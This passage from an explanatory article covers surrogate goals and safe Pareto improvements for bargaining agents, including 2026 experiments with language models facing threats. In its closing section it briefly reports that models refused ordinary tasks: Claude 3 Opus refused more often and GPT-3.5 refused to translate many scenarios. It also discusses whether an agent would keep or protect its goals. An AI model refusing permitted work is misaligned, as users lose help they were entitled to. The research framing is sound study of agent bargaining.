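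For instance, the game with armies has one equilibrium in which both sides behave alike, and each demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, the demands still clash one time in 16, but each country's expected payoff is 1.

Each country tells its representative to follow these instructions only if the other country gives matching ones, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. This is a program equilibrium, like two copies of CliqueBot. Without the condition, one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

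The countries could try to agree on a fair division instead, but each might expect to do better without a deal. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes this obstacle in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If each is sure the other will swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves. Both could still accept a change that preserves their chances of winning and makes a crash less harmful.

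### When are two games the same?

The argument rests on two assumptions about the agents:

- They never choose an option that is worse than another option whatever the others do, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
- Once those options are gone, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

The first assumption is standard in game theory, although it can fail if agents play repeatedly or can make further commitments. The second is more doubtful because people often coordinate on focal points, which depend on names and context. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that matters as part of the game, so that two games with different contexts count as different games.

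That answer defends the theory but doesn't solve a practical problem for designers. In the climate game with personas, small language models often reached different outcomes when only the wording of the personas changed. Someone who gives such a model a surrogate goal can't assume that it will treat a threat to that goal like a threat to the original one just because the numbers match.

### One side can sometimes act alone

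Surrogate goals are attractive partly because only the threatened party has to change its agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer use an example of two robots that share a resource to show how a one-sided change can work. Robot 1 can steal from the resource or use it as intended. Robot 2 can guard the resource, which slows both robots down, or allow free access. Each robot also chooses between two projects, and they work better when they choose the same one.

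By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 guards. Robot 1's owner can forbid stealing and tell the robot to score each choice of projects as it would have in the original situation. Robot 2's owner changes nothing, but Robot 2 now does better by allowing free access. The robots still face the same problem of choosing projects, and both owners gain at least 1 point whatever the robots choose.

An owner who can commit first might prefer to simply order Robot 1 to work on its favourite project and leave Robot 2 to adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may have a policy of resisting such pressure, or may want to protect a reputation for resisting it. The other side has no similar reason to resist a change that also benefits it.

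### What makes a good decoy

A surrogate goal works only if threateners believe the agent has it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that this conflicts with keeping the surrogate from interfering with the agent's ordinary work. Observers learn what an agent values mainly from what it does. If it never spends anything on preventing platinum spheres, they have little reason to think it cares about them, but any resources it does spend on this are wasted.

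Designers could avoid this trade-off by letting others inspect the agent's goals. But transparency can also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting, according to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If a threatener doesn't believe the agent holds the surrogate goal, it will threaten the original goal. The principal is then no worse off than before, as long as the agent still responds to such threats as usual.

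The agent also has to care about the surrogate as much as the original. If it cares less, threats against the original will be more effective, and threateners will keep making them. If it cares more, it may give up too much and attract more threats. Even if it cares about both equally, a surrogate can attract threats for other reasons. For example, death threats are illegal, but a threat to make a platinum sphere may not be.

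In Ana's example, if every threat hits the surrogate, she loses 4 units per threat instead of 6, so she is better off unless the number of threats rises by more than half. If only half of the threats hit the surrogate, she loses 5 units per threat on average, and a rise of more than a fifth leaves her worse off.

Designers will find it hard to get this balance exactly right, because a threatener may know better than they do how easily it could carry out a threat. Damaging Ana's business, for example, might be easier than she thinks. Baumann proposes making the surrogate a somewhat more attractive target, which deflects more threats but weakens the agent's bargaining position. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes another option, in which the agent gives in less often to threats against the original goal. This could go wrong if a threatener fails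 to understand the surrogate and threatens the original anyway.

Baumann warns that adopting a surrogate goal should not make threats less profitable. If it does, threateners might punish the agent for adopting it, and they would aim that punishment at what the principal really values. They have no such reason to oppose a surrogate goal that leaves threats as profitable as before.

A threatener could target both goals at once to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann suggests a surrogate that can grow, such as one where larger spheres are worse, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger sphere. The surrogate could apply only when someone makes a threat, which would keep it from interfering with normal work. But the agent would need to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

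The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an agent might not keep its surrogate goal. Once Alice truly cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replies that she could also value keeping her goals unchanged, but admits it is unclear how to build in such a commitment.

Choosing a surrogate is harder when several agents share an interest. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each of them picks a different surrogate. A threat to Alice's life puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her surrogate sphere puts pressure only on her. Bob may therefore go back to threatening her life. To prevent this, agents with similar goals would need similar surrogates, but an agent might prefer an unusual surrogate that few people threaten.

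### Would both sides accept?

A change that benefits everyone can still be hard to agree on, because each side may fear that accepting it will weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem with programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy. If the two defaults would lead to a bad outcome and both programs name the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise they keep to their defaults.

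In one example, two assistants are arranging a meeting between their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, while slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, the users don't meet. Programs that can renegotiate could fall back on slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate if they are certain that others won't punish them for it. A player gets its default outcome if the other side doesn't agree to an improvement, and something at least as good if the other side does.

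The players may still disagree about which improvement to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. They suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side demands, since all the best improvements in games like the desert dispute remove the war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require giving way like this. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept, and its list can depend on the other's. Under similar assumptions about punishment, players never expect to lose by accepting fallback outcomes that give each side at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each user's minimum is 1, which is what slot 3 gives them.

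The fallback doesn't reward stubbornness, because the second user would also get 1 by giving in and accepting slot 1. The lists must depend on each other because a program that always accepted slot 3 might end up with it even when the other side would have agreed to something better. The proof guarantees only this minimum, and it assumes that each side can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs.

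DiGiovanni and colleagues also suggest replacing a war over territory with a lottery in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would in the war. In the turf war, a draw with equal odds for the three Claude agents would have been such a lottery if they were evenly matched, though the Rust agent might have disputed that they were.

Payments can make more safe improvements possible but can also make it harder to choose between them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. When they combined payments with instructions to play a substitute game, safe improvements existed more often and were larger on average. But payments also tended to give the players more to bargain over, because one player can take a larger share of the gain at the other's expense.

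### Bargaining harder when failure is cheap

People who expect a failed negotiation to do less damage may demand more. In a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else would suffer the consequences.

Suppose Ana decides that threats no longer matter much and tells her agent to give in only three times out of five. Against a threatener that targets the surrogate, her expected loss falls from 4 to 3, but the threatener also collects less and has a reason to return to real threats. Against a threatener that ignores the surrogate, her expected loss is

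0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7

which is more than the 6 she lost before she had a surrogate at all.

One solution is to install the surrogate goal first and then let the agent decide what to demand. An agent that cares about the surrogate has something to lose if bargaining fails, so it has no reason to become more stubborn. If Ana sets the demands herself, she has less reason to be cautious, because she knows the damage will fall on the surrogate.

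The agenda describes two tests that the other side might apply before taking part. The first requires an agent to demand no more than it would if the other side refused to take part. The second is stricter and requires the agent to demand no more than it would have if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60% from everyone passes the first test, but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known. Researchers don't yet know whether the second test is necessary.

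### Language models and burning money

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model represents. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money.

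The aim was to make models give in to the second kind of threat exactly as often as they had given in to the first. The researchers compared three main methods:

- **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- **Three separate steps** had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The model took each step without seeing the earlier ones, so when it responded, it didn't know that the real threat was harmless.

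The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a bush fire. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave as usual in these cases. The last column shows roughly how much the methods changed the models' choices when they could reason before answering.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
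|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The researchers favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often. The comparison between the two best methods is weaker than it looks. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and when that model used the three-step method, it refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

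The researchers also had to add instructions to make the models respond sensibly to threats. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, from informal experience, that current models are still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

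These experiments test whether a model can treat two threats alike and otherwise behave normally. They don't test whether a surrogate would deflect real threats, because no other agent chose what to threaten. The surrogate goal may be especially hard to make credible with the three-step method, because it depends on software around the model, which a threatener would also have to inspect. The model was also limited to giving in or refusing. A real business might answer negative advertising with its own campaign, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A more direct test would let a second agent choose its threats, then measure how often it targets the surrogate and how much it extracts.
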